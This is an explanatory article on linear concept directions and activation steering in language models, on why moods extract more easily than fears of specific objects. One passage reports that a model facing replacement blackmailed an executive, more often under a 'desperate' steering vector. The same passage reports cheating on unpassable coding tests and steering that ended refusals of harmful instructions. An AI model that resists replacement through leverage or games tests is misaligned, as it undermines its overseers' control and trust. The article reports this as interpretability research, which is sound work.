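# Linear concept directions in language models: why moods are easier to extract than fears of specific objects

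## What a concept direction is, and where the gap between moods and fears was reported

Representation engineering is a set of techniques for finding how a language model encodes a concept in its internal activations and using that encoding to read or change what the model does. The concept may be a mood, a personality, a political leaning, or a habit such as refusing dangerous requests. Most of the methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that simple vector arithmetic can measure how much of the concept is present or add more of it. This worked early and easily for moods such as anger, but *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, 2026) reported that it mostly failed for fears of particular things, such as snakes or marriage. The reason for this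 gap bears on whether language models encode narrow concepts as directions at all.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the approach. It studies patterns of activity across many neurons, whereas mechanistic interpretability, the established alternative, builds explanations up from single neurons and the circuits between them. The paper covered both reading and controlling a model's representations, and its test cases included emotions. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) later surveyed more than 130 papers and described their common core as a pipeline that identifies how a model represents a concept, then steers that representation on new inputs.

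### Tokens, blocks and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers called transformer blocks. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 of them. A token's activation at a block is the list of numbers the block outputs at that token's position, which in this model is several thousand numbers long. A 50-token prompt therefore produces 50 × 32 = 1,600 activations, and anyone looking for a concept has to choose which ones to examine.

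Each block adds to a token's activation in two steps. First, the attention layer computes weights, summing to 1, over that token and the tokens before it, and adds a mixture of their transformed activations in those proportions. This brings in information from elsewhere in the text. Then a small feed-forward network processes each token separately and adds its own output. Because both steps add to the incoming activation rather than replace it, a vector that a researcher adds at block 10 is still present at block 20, where later computations can use it, unless a block in between cancels it.

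### Measuring and moving along a direction

An activation of *k* numbers is a point in a *k*-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a vector *v* of length 1. The projection of an activation *h* onto *v* is the sum of the products of their entries,

*h · v* = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*ₖ*v*ₖ,

and it measures how far *h* extends along *v*. If *v* is the direction for anger, a large projection should mean that the model is processing or about to write something angry. Steering replaces the activation by

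*h* → *h* + ε*v*,

where the steering strength ε is a number that the researcher chooses. A positive ε strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Let *v* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let the activation be *h* = (3, 1). The projection of *h* onto *v* is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. Steering with ε = 2 moves the activation to (4.2, 2.6) and raises its projection by ε, to 4.6. Its component along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) stays at 1.8. Steering with ε = −2 instead moves the activation to (1.8, −0.6) and lowers its projection to 0.6. In a real model, Davarmanesh and colleagues extract a separate vector for each block, add it at every token position, and let the model continue writing from the altered activations.

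Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on how one measures angles, and a model's predictions don't determine which measure to use. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) pointed out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that stretching or shearing a model's final representations can change the angles but leave the predictions identical, if the vectors that stand for output words are adjusted to compensate. The usual extraction methods still use the ordinary dot product, as the example does.

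### Three claims under one name

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space, but researchers have used the phrase to mean different things. Park and colleagues distinguished three interpretations and noted that it is not clear in advance how they relate. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, go further and treat the hypothesis as a family of claims about different mathematical objects. For moods and fears, it helps to ask separately whether a concept is readable, steerable, and additive.

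A concept is readable if a linear classifier can detect it: there are weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w · h* + *b* comes out positive on texts with the concept and negative on texts without it, up to some tolerated error. It is steerable if adding a multiple of some vector makes the model's output express it, ideally while leaving unrelated concepts alone. Additivity concerns how concepts combine. It holds if the activation is a weighted sum,

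*h* = *z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ + … ,

with one fixed vector *a*ᵢ for each concept and a coefficient *z*ᵢ for how much of it the text contains. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) states the hypothesis in this form, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) adds the requirement that only a limited number of coefficients differ from zero for any one text. If additivity held all the way down, the activation for a fear of snakes might be nothing more than a fear vector plus a snake vector.

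A concept that can be read from an activation can't always be steered, because later blocks may not use that information. For this reason, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether a model forms a representation and whether it uses it. A classifier can show only that the representation formed. Classifiers also pick up whatever accompanies the concept in their training data. In an example from Park and colleagues, if French texts were disproportionately about men, a classifier for French would partly learn to detect male subjects, so its weights would make a poor vector for changing only the language.

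Conversely, a direction that can produce a concept may fail to classify texts by it. Suppose the model expresses a concept when one coordinate is either very high or very low, but not in between. Pushing that coordinate high enough will always produce the concept, but no single threshold separates the texts that have it from those that don't.

Even when a model stores concepts as a sum, a linear classifier may not be able to read them. Suppose three concepts lie on a single line, with vectors 1, 2 and 3, and exactly one is present at a time. An activation of 2 identifies the middle concept, but a linear classifier can't separate it from the other two because it can only split the line at one point. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved a general version of this in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. If a model stores *m* concepts as a sum and at most *k* are present in a given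 text, a nonlinear decoder can recover them all from on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions. A linear decoder needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) dimensions, which grows nearly with the square of *k*.

Even where a concept is both additive and readable, the vector used to read it may differ from the vector used to add it. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the concepts "cat" and "happy". If the model adds (1, 0) for cat and (0.6, 0.8) for happy, then projecting a happy text with no cat in it onto the cat vector gives 0.6, a false alarm. The weights (1, −0.75) avoid this, since they give 1 for cat and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for happy. But adding those weights to an activation would insert a cat and also remove some happiness. Yao and colleagues complain that researchers routinely treat the two kinds of vector as interchangeable because a computer stores both as lists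 of the same length. One common method of concept extraction does this by fitting a classifier and then steering with its weights, so a poor steering result may mean only that the weights were the wrong vector to add.

Additivity makes a concept steerable only if later blocks respond to the component in question, though Garg and colleagues write as if additivity were enough. Neither readability nor steerability implies additivity. For example, the activation for "afraid of snakes" could contain a component that occurs in neither "afraid" nor "snakes". Classifiers for fear and for snakes would still work, and so would each steering vector on its own, but the sum of the two vectors would lack that component.

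Park and colleagues proved that reading directions and steering directions coincide under an inner product chosen so that concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. Lee and colleagues object that the proof covers only the last layer before the output words, while experimenters find the clearest linear structure and the most effective steering in the middle of the network, a mismatch nobody has yet explained.

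The survey also shows why the question "is the linear representation hypothesis true?" has no useful answer. The claim that all features are directions has counterexamples, such as the circle in which some models arrange the days of the week, while the claim that some features are directions can't be refuted, because a defender can always drop a feature that fails. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. A claim about a fear of snakes would specify one block of one model, a set of texts, and which of the three properties it concerns.

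### What Davarmanesh and colleagues reported

Davarmanesh and colleagues draw the contrast between moods and fears in their discussion section. Citing Zou and colleagues, they write that linear methods had made it simple to extract vectors for concepts like anger or happiness. They say the same approaches "struggled to extract more complex concepts (fears of specific objects, for example)".

They do not define "complex", but fear in general is one of the easy cases, as a basic emotion in the experiments of Zou and colleagues. Fear becomes harder to extract when it has a specific object. The scores in the paper fit this reading. On a benchmark of 512 concepts, Davarmanesh and colleagues extracted directions from Llama-3.1-8B by the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. They then scored the steered answers by the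 share of test questions on which a judge model found the concept. When they read the activations at the token that the benchmark's creators had used, a formatting marker near the end of the prompt, moods averaged 97.1% and fears of particular things 5.9%. Love of a particular place, another common emotion with an object, averaged 15.4%. The classes also have different test questions, so this comparison cannot prove that the object alone is responsible, but the low score for love of places makes it hard to attribute the gap to something peculiar to fear.

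The phrase "linear methods" could also mislead, because one of the methods, the recursive feature machine, is a nonlinear predictor. Researchers can use it to find the input directions its predictions depend on most. The gap was nearly as wide with this method, at 99.0% for moods and 10.3% for fears, so more flexible fitting did not close it. All the methods output a single direction per block, which is why the failure looks like evidence against linear representation.

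### A missing direction or a missed one

The failure has two possible explanations. The first is that the direction does not exist. The model might encode a fear of marriage as a curved or many-dimensional pattern, or differently in each context, so that no single vector would produce the fear across a range of questions and better extraction would not help. The second is that the direction exists but the procedure missed it, because the researcher read the wrong token, labelled the examples badly, or steered at the wrong blocks or strengths.

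Davarmanesh and colleagues favour the explanation that the direction exists but was missed, and they suggest how this could happen. To collect activations with the concept, experimenters begin each prompt with a sentence telling the model to play someone afraid of snakes. That sentence matters a great deal if the question that follows is "What is your greatest fear?" but perhaps hardly at all if it is "What color is the sky?". The usual procedure labels both prompts as full examples of the fear, so the second kind may dilute or distort the extracted direction.

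Researchers have missed a linear direction before. Lee and colleagues recount how researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a small model that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. The classifiers were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly. Classifiers trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's were 99% accurate, so the model had encoded the board linearly, but relative to the current player rather than by color.

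Repeated failures to extract a fear vector are compatible with both explanations, but one vector that reliably produces the fear is enough to show that a steering direction exists for it. Davarmanesh and colleagues found such vectors by keeping the same model, prompts and subtraction but reading the activations at a neighbouring formatting marker. The average steering score for fears rose from 5.9% to 72.5%, while the average for moods fell to 53.9%. For most of these fears, then, the low score came from the procedure. But steering scores measure only steerability, so they can't distinguish a separate direction for fear of snakes from the sum of a fear vector and a snake vector.

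## Finding a direction for anger, happiness and other basic emotions

Researchers studied sentiment before specific emotions. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a model only to predict the next token in reviews, and found that one of its neurons tracked how positive or negative the text was. Tigges and colleagues (2024) showed that language models represent sentiment along a direction, that this direction influences what the models write, and that context such as a negation affects it. Specific emotions are harder because anger, fear, sadness and disgust are all negative, so a direction for anger has to distinguish it from other unpleasant states as well as from pleasant ones.

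### The 2023 procedure

Zou and colleagues ran their emotion experiments on Meta's chat model LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. They used the six emotions that psychologist Paul Ekman identified as basic: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. With GPT-4, they collected more than 1,200 short scenarios, each meant to evoke one emotion without any word that would reveal it. One anger scenario is "Someone parks their car blocking your driveway", and one fear scenario is "Getting lost in an unfamiliar city without a working phone". The fear scenario has a specific object, but if the object varies from one scenario to the next, a procedure that extracts what the scenarios share will find fear rather than unfamiliar cities.

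Before extracting any direction, the researchers passed the scenarios through the model and plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together. Six clusters formed gradually from the model's early blocks to its later ones. Scenarios that mix two emotions, such as clearing out a workspace for retirement, formed their own clusters. Clusters in a t-SNE plot don't show that a direction exists, because the method distorts distances to fit the points into two dimensions.

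The extraction begins with a prompt template that names the emotion. For anger, the user's turn asks the model to consider the anger in a scenario and then gives the scenario. The prompt ends at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Zou and colleagues included the request to consider the emotion because showing a model vivid scenarios did not guarantee a clear response in its activations.

They then record the activation of the last token. The model predicts its next word from that position, so if it is about to answer a question about the anger in the scenario, information about that anger should be available there. They also tried reading the token that names the concept. In a related task, judging how pleasant a scenario is, the "happiness" token gave high accuracy in the middle blocks, and the last token gave high accuracy in the middle and later blocks.

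Next they group the scenarios into pairs, subtract one activation in each pair from the other, and scale the differences to the same length. The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share, including most of the template's effect. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough. Ideally only one scenario in each pair has the emotion, though random pairs worked too.

The emotion's direction is the first principal component of these differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. The order of subtraction matters because principal component analysis measures variation around an average. If every difference pointed towards anger, subtracting the average would remove most of the anger, and the analysis would pick up some leftover contrast between scenarios. If half the differences point away from anger, they vary mainly in anger. This probably explains why Zou and colleagues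 captured more of the variance when they shuffled the pairs first. A principal component has no built-in sign, so they use the labels to decide which end stands for anger.

To test the direction, they project the activations for new scenarios onto it and predict the emotion from the scores. They call the emotion vectors "highly effective" classifiers but give no accuracy figure. They do report accuracy for probability and risk. For each, they extracted a direction from 50 pairs, chose the best block using 25 more, and checked whether the projection ranked the two members of new pairs correctly. It did for 92.6% of the probability pairs and 90.7% of the risk pairs.

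Adding the emotion vectors at the blocks where they detected emotions well changed the tone of the model's answers as expected, as shown by examples. The one side effect measured was compliance with harmful instructions. The unsteered model complied with none of 500 such instructions. Adding the sadness vector left the rate at 0%, while adding the happiness vector raised it to 100%. The sadness result works as a control, since it suggests that the refusals didn't collapse merely because the activations had been disturbed. But compliance doesn't measure happiness, so the evidence that the happiness vector makes the model write happily is still limited to examples.

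They also recognised that steering with a fixed vector is limited because it pushes every input the same way, whatever the input says. In their tests, vectors recomputed for each input from two contrasting prompts controlled the model better.

### Accuracy on the scenarios and on other text

Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) report the missing accuracies for emotions in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*. They applied the same procedure to the same scenarios in newer models, including the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Each pair contained one text with the target emotion and one with any other emotion. A prediction counted as correct if the text with the target emotion had the larger projection, so guessing would score 50%. They also extracted vectors from human-written texts such as tweets, and tested whether vectors from the scenarios worked on those texts.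 The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, which do not include disgust for tweets.

| Emotion | Scenarios | Tweets, vector from tweets | Tweets, vector from scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 99.5% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| Disgust | 99.5% | – | – |
| Fear | 100% | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Happiness | 100% | 75.5% | 75.5% |
| Sadness | 100% | 74.5% | 79.0% |
| Surprise | 95.0% | 68.0% | 76.0% |

The near-perfect scores in the first column somewhat overstate how well the vectors work. Each is the highest score across all 32 blocks, and Maheswaran and Desarkar describe the test set as a different pairing of the samples, so the individual scenarios may not have been new. The last column is better evidence, because vectors from tidy, machine-written scenarios identified the emotion of tweets at least as well as vectors from tweets did, except for anger, where they scored half a point lower. On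 Maheswaran and Desarkar's other collections, which include written dialogues, the scenario vectors scored between 77% and 97%. These results show that the vectors capture more than the style of GPT-4's scenarios.

Maheswaran and Desarkar trained linear classifiers to tell the six emotions apart at each block, and found that the wording of the prompt affected where in the network the emotion was readable. On the scenarios, a classifier reached 97% even without an instruction in the prompt. On tweets, the best classifier reached 57% without an instruction and 81% when the prompt asked the model to identify the emotion. They propose that a model keeps the emotion in its later activations if it will need it for the next word, and otherwise may overwrite it. They use this to reconcile two earlier studies, one of which located emotions in the early blocks and the other in the intermediate ones.

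However, the prompt did not have to name the target emotion. When the instruction was only to infer an emotion from the scenario, the vectors' accuracy rose, dipped in the early blocks, and then recovered to a higher level than with the prompt that named the emotion.

Even when an emotion can be read from a model, the model may make little use of it. On EmoBench, a set of complicated emotional situations with six possible answers each, Llama-3.1-8B chose the right emotion 26.5% of the time when it answered directly and 42.5% when it first reasoned step by step. Maheswaran and Desarkar also warn that directions for finer-grained emotions may be less distinct than those for the basic six, because the emotions overlap.

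### 171 emotions in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extended the search to 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 one-paragraph stories per emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. For each story, they averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. To get an emotion's vector, they took the average over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed the directions that accounted for half of the variation in activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, although their main findings held without this step.

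They checked the vectors on text unlike the stories. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The prompts differed by a single digit, which made the dose either a safe 1,000 mg or a dangerous 8,000 mg, so any difference in the vectors' activity had to come from what the dose meant. The "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, but only in the later blocks. Negation showed a similar progression. In the early blocks, the vector for an emotion was about equally active whether a user reported feeling it or not feeling it. By the late blocks, its activity for the negated version had dropped almost to zero.

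Sofroniew and colleagues also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the scoring system used in chess. The activation of the "blissful" vector on an activity correlated with the model's preference for it (*r* = 0.71), while the activation of the "hostile" vector correlated negatively (*r* = −0.74). They then added each of 35 emotion vectors to the tokens that described an activity. The blissful vector raised the ratings by 212 points on average and the hostile vector lowered them by 303. Across the 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with preference predicted the effect of adding it (*r* = 0.85), so for these emotions a single vector worked well for both reading and steering.

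Adding the vectors also changed the model's behavior. In one test scenario, the model plays a company's email assistant that is about to be replaced, and it learns that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.05, measured as a fraction of the typical activation length, raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector at the same strength lowered it to zero. With the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At high strengths, the model sometimes exposed the affair to the whole company, which removed its leverage over the executive.

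On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, increasing the steering strength of the "desperate" direction from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one transcript with added desperation, the model cheated but its writing showed no clear sign of desperation. A judge that checks the text for a concept, as on the 512-concept benchmark, would have scored the steering in that case as a failure.

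The vectors track the emotion relevant to the words at hand, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of a lasting state that belongs to one character. The vectors' activity at the colon just before the assistant's reply predicted the emotion of the reply (*r* = 0.87) much better than their activity at the end of the user's message did (*r* = 0.59). When the researchers extracted vectors from dialogues, each emotion had two nearly perpendicular directions, one for the speaker and one for the other party. It made no difference whether the speaker was the human, the assistant or an invented character. So even for an easy concept such as happiness, we need to specify whose happiness a direction represents.

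### Do opposite emotions point in opposite directions?

Psychologists often arrange emotions by valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and by arousal, or intensity. The emotion vectors from Claude have much the same arrangement. Sofroniew and colleagues applied principal component analysis to them and compared the two main axes with human ratings of 45 emotions. The first axis accounted for 26% of the variation and correlated with valence at 0.81. The second accounted for 15% and correlated with arousal at 0.66.

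*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) reports a similar first axis in smaller models. The study used Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, with neutral sentences that a model had rewritten in several emotions, so that emotion was the main difference between versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, anger and fear fell at one end of the first axis and happiness and excitement at the other, and the order of emotions stayed nearly the same from block to block. Reichman and colleagues interpret the second axis as a sense of control, not arousal, so the studies agree more firmly on valence than on any other dimension.

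Reichman and colleagues then compared the rewritten sentences with eight collections of human-written text, in English and five other languages. The average activation for each emotion pointed in a similar direction in both kinds of text, with cosine similarities averaging 0.83 to 0.94. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. But even when the averages are stable, the activations for individual texts can still overlap a lot between emotions. Linear classifiers working within the emotional subspace identified the emotion of human-written text only 39–47% of the time on average, which they describe as above chance.

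Their steering results are less relevant to single directions, because they trained a small neural network for each emotion that computed a separate shift for every input. For English text, this raised the share of cases in which Llama-3.1-8B named the target emotion from 9% to 83% on average, and from 7% to 68% for fear, but a fixed vector might do worse.

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, reached an apparently contrary result. Jeong extracted vectors for 20 emotions from models of up to 8 billion parameters. In the models where the comparison gave usable results, the emotion vectors were clearly more distinct from one another than the activations for unrelated neutral sentences were. But opposite emotions did not have a negative cosine similarity in any model. The lowest values were 0.182 for loving and hostile, in Mistral 7B, and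 0.322 for happy and sad, in SmolLM2. Jeong concluded that Anthropic's method does not transfer directly to small models.

Jeong subtracted the average activation for neutral text, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues subtracted the average over all emotions. This choice can greatly change how similar two emotions appear. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the first for how emotional a text is and the second for its valence, and that relative to neutral text, happy texts lie at (2, 1) and sad texts at (2, −1). The cosine similarity of these vectors is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6, so happiness and sadness seem alike. Subtracting their average, (2, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites.

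Subtracting the average emotion guarantees some negative similarities, because the resulting vectors sum to zero. Negative similarities in Claude are therefore weak evidence for valence by themselves. It is stronger evidence that the negative pairs are the ones people regard as opposites, and that the main axis follows human ratings. Reichman and colleagues also subtracted the average from their data before extracting axes, and they found the valence-like ordering in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in which Jeong found no opposites. The choice of baseline may therefore explain much of the disagreement. Jeong allows that activations' general tendency to point in similar directions may hide a weak valence structure. Recomputing Jeong's vectors with the average emotion subtracted would test this.

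Jeong mainly compared two ways of obtaining activations. In one, the model wrote ten stories for each emotion, and in the other it read three prepared passages. Writing gave more distinct vectors in all seven cases where Jeong could compare the two. In SmolLM2, the average similarity between emotion vectors was 0.357 with written stories and 0.665 with prepared passages. The advantage may not come from writing itself, because the methods also differed in the number of texts and in the token from which Jeong took activations, which was the middle one for stories and the last one for passages.

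The vectors worked for steering despite the lack of opposites. Jeong steered nine models with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters, and an independent emotion classifier detected the expected shift in 37 of 40 comparisons. In GPT-2, the smallest model, steering an aggressive text towards calm took effect abruptly. When the steering strength increased from 0.01 to 0.02, the classifier's probability for anger fell from 0.945 to 0.041, while its probability for joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527.

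### What might make moods easy

All of these studies used general emotions, not fears of particular objects, so they can test explanations of the gap only indirectly.

One explanation is that a mood can affect almost any answer. An angry person may sound angry even when talking about the weather, while a fear of snakes is unlikely to show until snakes come up. Sofroniew and colleagues found some support for the claim about moods. They gave the model two messages about a couple planning an anniversary party, identical except that things had been "really hard" lately in one and "really good" in the other. In the later blocks, the difference in happiness persisted through the identical description of the party and was very pronounced just before the reply.

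But moods also fade when they are irrelevant. In another experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character had. It was right 71.3% of the time when the character expressed the emotion naturally, but only 38.6% of the time when the character discussed a neutral topic and left the emotion unexpressed. Guessing would give 6.7%. The classifier also performed poorly on ordinary documents, so they suspected it had learned quirks of its training dialogues, and even the 38.6% may be too high. These studies show that moods persist to some degree, but they don't establish that moods persist more than object-directed fears do, or that this causes the gap.

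Moods may also be easy to extract because they are common in training text, but this is a conjecture, since none of the five studies relates how often a concept occurs to how easily its direction can be extracted. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that training produces emotion representations because they help a model predict what a frustrated customer or a desperate character will say next. They also found that emotion vectors were active in similar patterns before and after Claude's training as an assistant, which suggests that the representations come mostly from the earlier training on human writing. However, they decline to claim that models represent emotions more strongly than other concepts, such as hunger or physical soreness. The nearest evidence on frequency comes from a comparison of languages. Reichman and colleagues found somewhat more distorted emotional structure in Hindi,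 which they regard as poorly covered in training, yet steering in Hindi still raised the rate of the target emotion by roughly 50 percentage points.

The third candidate explanation is that moods have clear opposites. Subtracting sad texts from happy ones gives a large contrast because the two sets differ from neutral text in opposite ways. The natural counterpart of a fear of snakes is only its absence, and most texts already lack that fear. Surprise and disgust offer a rough test, since neither has an obvious opposite. In Maheswaran and Desarkar's results for Llama-3.1-8B, surprise had the lowest accuracy of the emotions tested in every collection of text, but it still reached 95% on the scenarios, where disgust reached 99.5%. Together with Jeong's successful steering, this suggests that opposites may help but are not necessary. None of the studies varied the presence of an opposite while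 holding the rest of the procedure fixed.

The materials could also have made emotions look easier to extract in early work than they were. Zou and colleagues used only scenarios written to evoke the target emotion, then asked the model about that emotion. But moods also scored well on the 512-concept benchmark, which used role-play prefixes instead, so better materials cannot be the whole reason moods are easier to extract.

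## Writing the prompts for a fear of one object

To compare moods with narrower concepts, researchers need one recipe for training data that works for both. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin, *Science*, 19 February 2026) provides one and applies it to 512 concepts. Those concepts became the benchmark that revealed the gap between moods and fears.

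### The 512 concepts

The benchmark has five classes of roughly 100 concepts each. The examples below come from the MIT News article *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* (2026) and from the steered answers that Davarmanesh and colleagues published.

| Class | Examples |
|---|---|
| Fears | marriage, insects, buttons, bacteria, mushrooms, fire, numbers, blushing, becoming ugly |
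| Loved places | Boston, Kuala Lumpur, Cairo, Anchorage, Bogotá |
| Experts | medievalist, social influencer, number theorist, demographer, ecologist |
| Personas | Ada Lovelace, Neil deGrasse Tyson, Aristotle, Adam Smith, Gregor Mendel |
| Moods | boastful, detachedly amused, overjoyed, irritated, blunt, sarcastically playful |

The mood class is broader than the six basic emotions that Zou and colleagues used. It includes "blunt" and "sarcastically playful", which describe a way of speaking as much as a feeling, so the high scores for moods may partly reflect how easily steering changes a model's tone.

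Fears and loved places each combine one attitude with an object that differs from concept to concept. Only the object distinguishes one fear from another, so a vector that made the model generally fearful would be wrong for every concept in the fear class. Moods avoid this problem because they have no object. The objects of fear also vary a great deal. Fear of fire is common and fear of buttons is rare, while some fears, such as those of blushing or becoming ugly, are about something that happens to a person rather than a physical thing. Scores for individual fears could test the conjecture that moods are easy to extract because they are common in training text, but Davarmanesh and colleagues report only averages for each class.

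The first version of the *Science* paper, *Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025), did not have this benchmark. It steered models towards concepts including programming languages, human languages and Shakespearean English, and could steer towards several at once by adding a weighted sum of their vectors. It also tested how well concepts can be read. In one test, it combined predictors trained on every block of Llama-3.1-8B to detect hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) in a collection of texts. On this task, recursive feature machines, which are nonlinear, had almost no advantage over logistic regression, which is linear, with accuracies of 93.8% and 93.5% respectively.

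According to the *Science* version, concept vectors also transfer between human languages. Patringenaru (2026) writes in *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* that the method worked in Chinese and Hindi as well as English and improved performance on narrow tasks such as translating Python code into C++. Finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training prompts and less than a minute on a single A100 graphics processor. The researchers could not test closed commercial models such as Claude because the method needs access to the activations.

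They also compared three Llama models and concluded that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". Three models are too few to separate the effects of age, size and general ability, and the ranking depends on the extraction method. With Davarmanesh and colleagues' method, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 94.8% across the five classes, ahead of Llama-3.3-70B at 83.0% and Llama-3.1-70B at 72.5%. A model's low score, like a concept's, may therefore come from the procedure.

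### The training prompts

The researchers start with 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it" and "Truth is objective", and put a question before each one asking for the model's thoughts on it. They then divide the prompts into two equal sets. For the fear of marriage, one set also begins each prompt with "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", and the other has no prefix. Every prompt ends with the same formatting markers, which open the assistant's turn, so the researchers can read the same token in both sets.

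The statements stay the same for every concept, and only the prefix changes. Moving from a fear of marriage to a fear of buttons takes one new word, which makes the recipe practical for 512 concepts. But the statements have nothing to do with the fear, so the prefix alone has to convey it. MIT News illustrates the method differently, with 100 prompts that clearly relate to conspiracies and 100 that don't.

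Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method can activate concepts in ways that prompting cannot. That may be true of behavior a model has learned to refuse, but the training data for a fear of marriage rely on a one-sentence prompt to evoke it. A vector for this fear is therefore interesting mainly for what it shows about how the model encodes the concept.

The two sets contain different statements, so the difference between their averages comes partly from the statements and not only from the prefix. In any one direction, random assignment leaves a chance difference of about √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.1 times the typical variation between statements. Using each statement twice, once with the prefix and once without, would remove most of this noise. Davarmanesh and colleagues pair prompts this way in their plots of the activations.

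However, this kind of noise is probably not why fears are harder to extract. In two larger models, Davarmanesh and colleagues tripled the number of statements to 1,200, which should cut the noise by about 40%. With the usual all-or-nothing labels, the score for fears fell slightly, from 56.6% to 55.4% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 60.6% to 57.2% in Llama-3.3-70B. The problem may instead lie in how the two sets differ.

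### What the contrast contains

A prompt that begins "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage" differs from one without a prefix in several ways at once. The average difference between their activations can be written as

*d* = *r* + *f* + *o* + *l*,

where *r* is the effect of telling the model to play someone, *f* is the effect of fear in general, *o* is the effect of mentioning the object, and *l* is the effect of linking the two, so that the fear is about marriage. This is an analysis of the prompts and not a result from either paper, since neither measured the four parts. Nor does it assume that the model adds concepts together, because *l* is by definition whatever the other three parts leave over. If fear and marriage simply add, *l* is zero.

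The role-play part *r* includes any effect of adding a sentence, whatever the sentence is about. For example, the prefix shifts every token after it to a later position. Davarmanesh and colleagues suspect that effects like this explain why choosing tokens by how far their activations move worked less well than choosing them by attention to the prefix.

Each prompt is labelled only by whether it has the prefix, so the four parts have no labels of their own. The instruction to personify someone appears in all 200 prefixed prompts and in none of the others. A classifier could therefore separate the two sets perfectly by detecting role-play, without using fear or marriage. The difference in means includes all four parts, but their proportions depend on the token and block where the researcher measures it.

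Those proportions matter because researchers scale the vector to length 1 before steering. Suppose the four parts are perpendicular, with role-play and fear each three times as long as the object and the link. The whole difference then has length √(9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = √20 ≈ 4.47. Steering at strength 0.6 moves the activation by 0.6 × 3/4.47 ≈ 0.40 towards fear but only 0.6 × 1/4.47 ≈ 0.13 towards marriage. The vector for a fear of snakes would have the same role-play and fear parts, so its cosine similarity with the vector for marriage would be 18/20 = 0.9. Both vectors would make the model play a frightened character but would have little effect on what the character fears.

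A mood vector can't fail in this way, because a mood has no specific object for the vector to leave out. If the mood prefixes follow the same pattern, the contrast for "irritated" contains only role-play and irritation. Extra role-play does little harm and may even help, since a theatrical answer is more likely to display the mood.

Davarmanesh and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a fear of bacteria and asked it for the scariest thing in the world. With a vector from the token that the benchmark's creators had used, the model wrote stage directions for a shudder and a whimper and described a never-ending nightmare, but failed to mention bacteria. With a vector from a token chosen by its attention to the prefix, it named tapeworms in contaminated water. Steering also failed in an example from the class of loved places, where a vector for Anchorage produced the right attitude, in a peaceful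 memory, but the memory was of Big Sur, in California.

These answers are weak evidence for the size of each part. Davarmanesh and colleagues chose them to illustrate the effect of their improvements, and an unsteered model would also give a frightening answer if asked about the scariest thing in the world. Only the shudder and the whimper suggest that the vector added fear or role-play.

The prompts can't fully explain the gap either. The same prompts worked for most fears at the neighbouring marker, so information about the object does reach the end of the prompt. On this analysis, the object part would be small at one marker and larger at the next.

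### Changing the comparison set

The four parts also show what a researcher would gain or lose by comparing the prefixed prompts with something other than unprefixed prompts. In the table, *o*′ and *l*′ are the object and link parts for snakes, *g* is the effect of love in general, and *k* is its link to marriage. The last column gives the expected effect of steering with what remains, which again comes from analysis rather than experiment.

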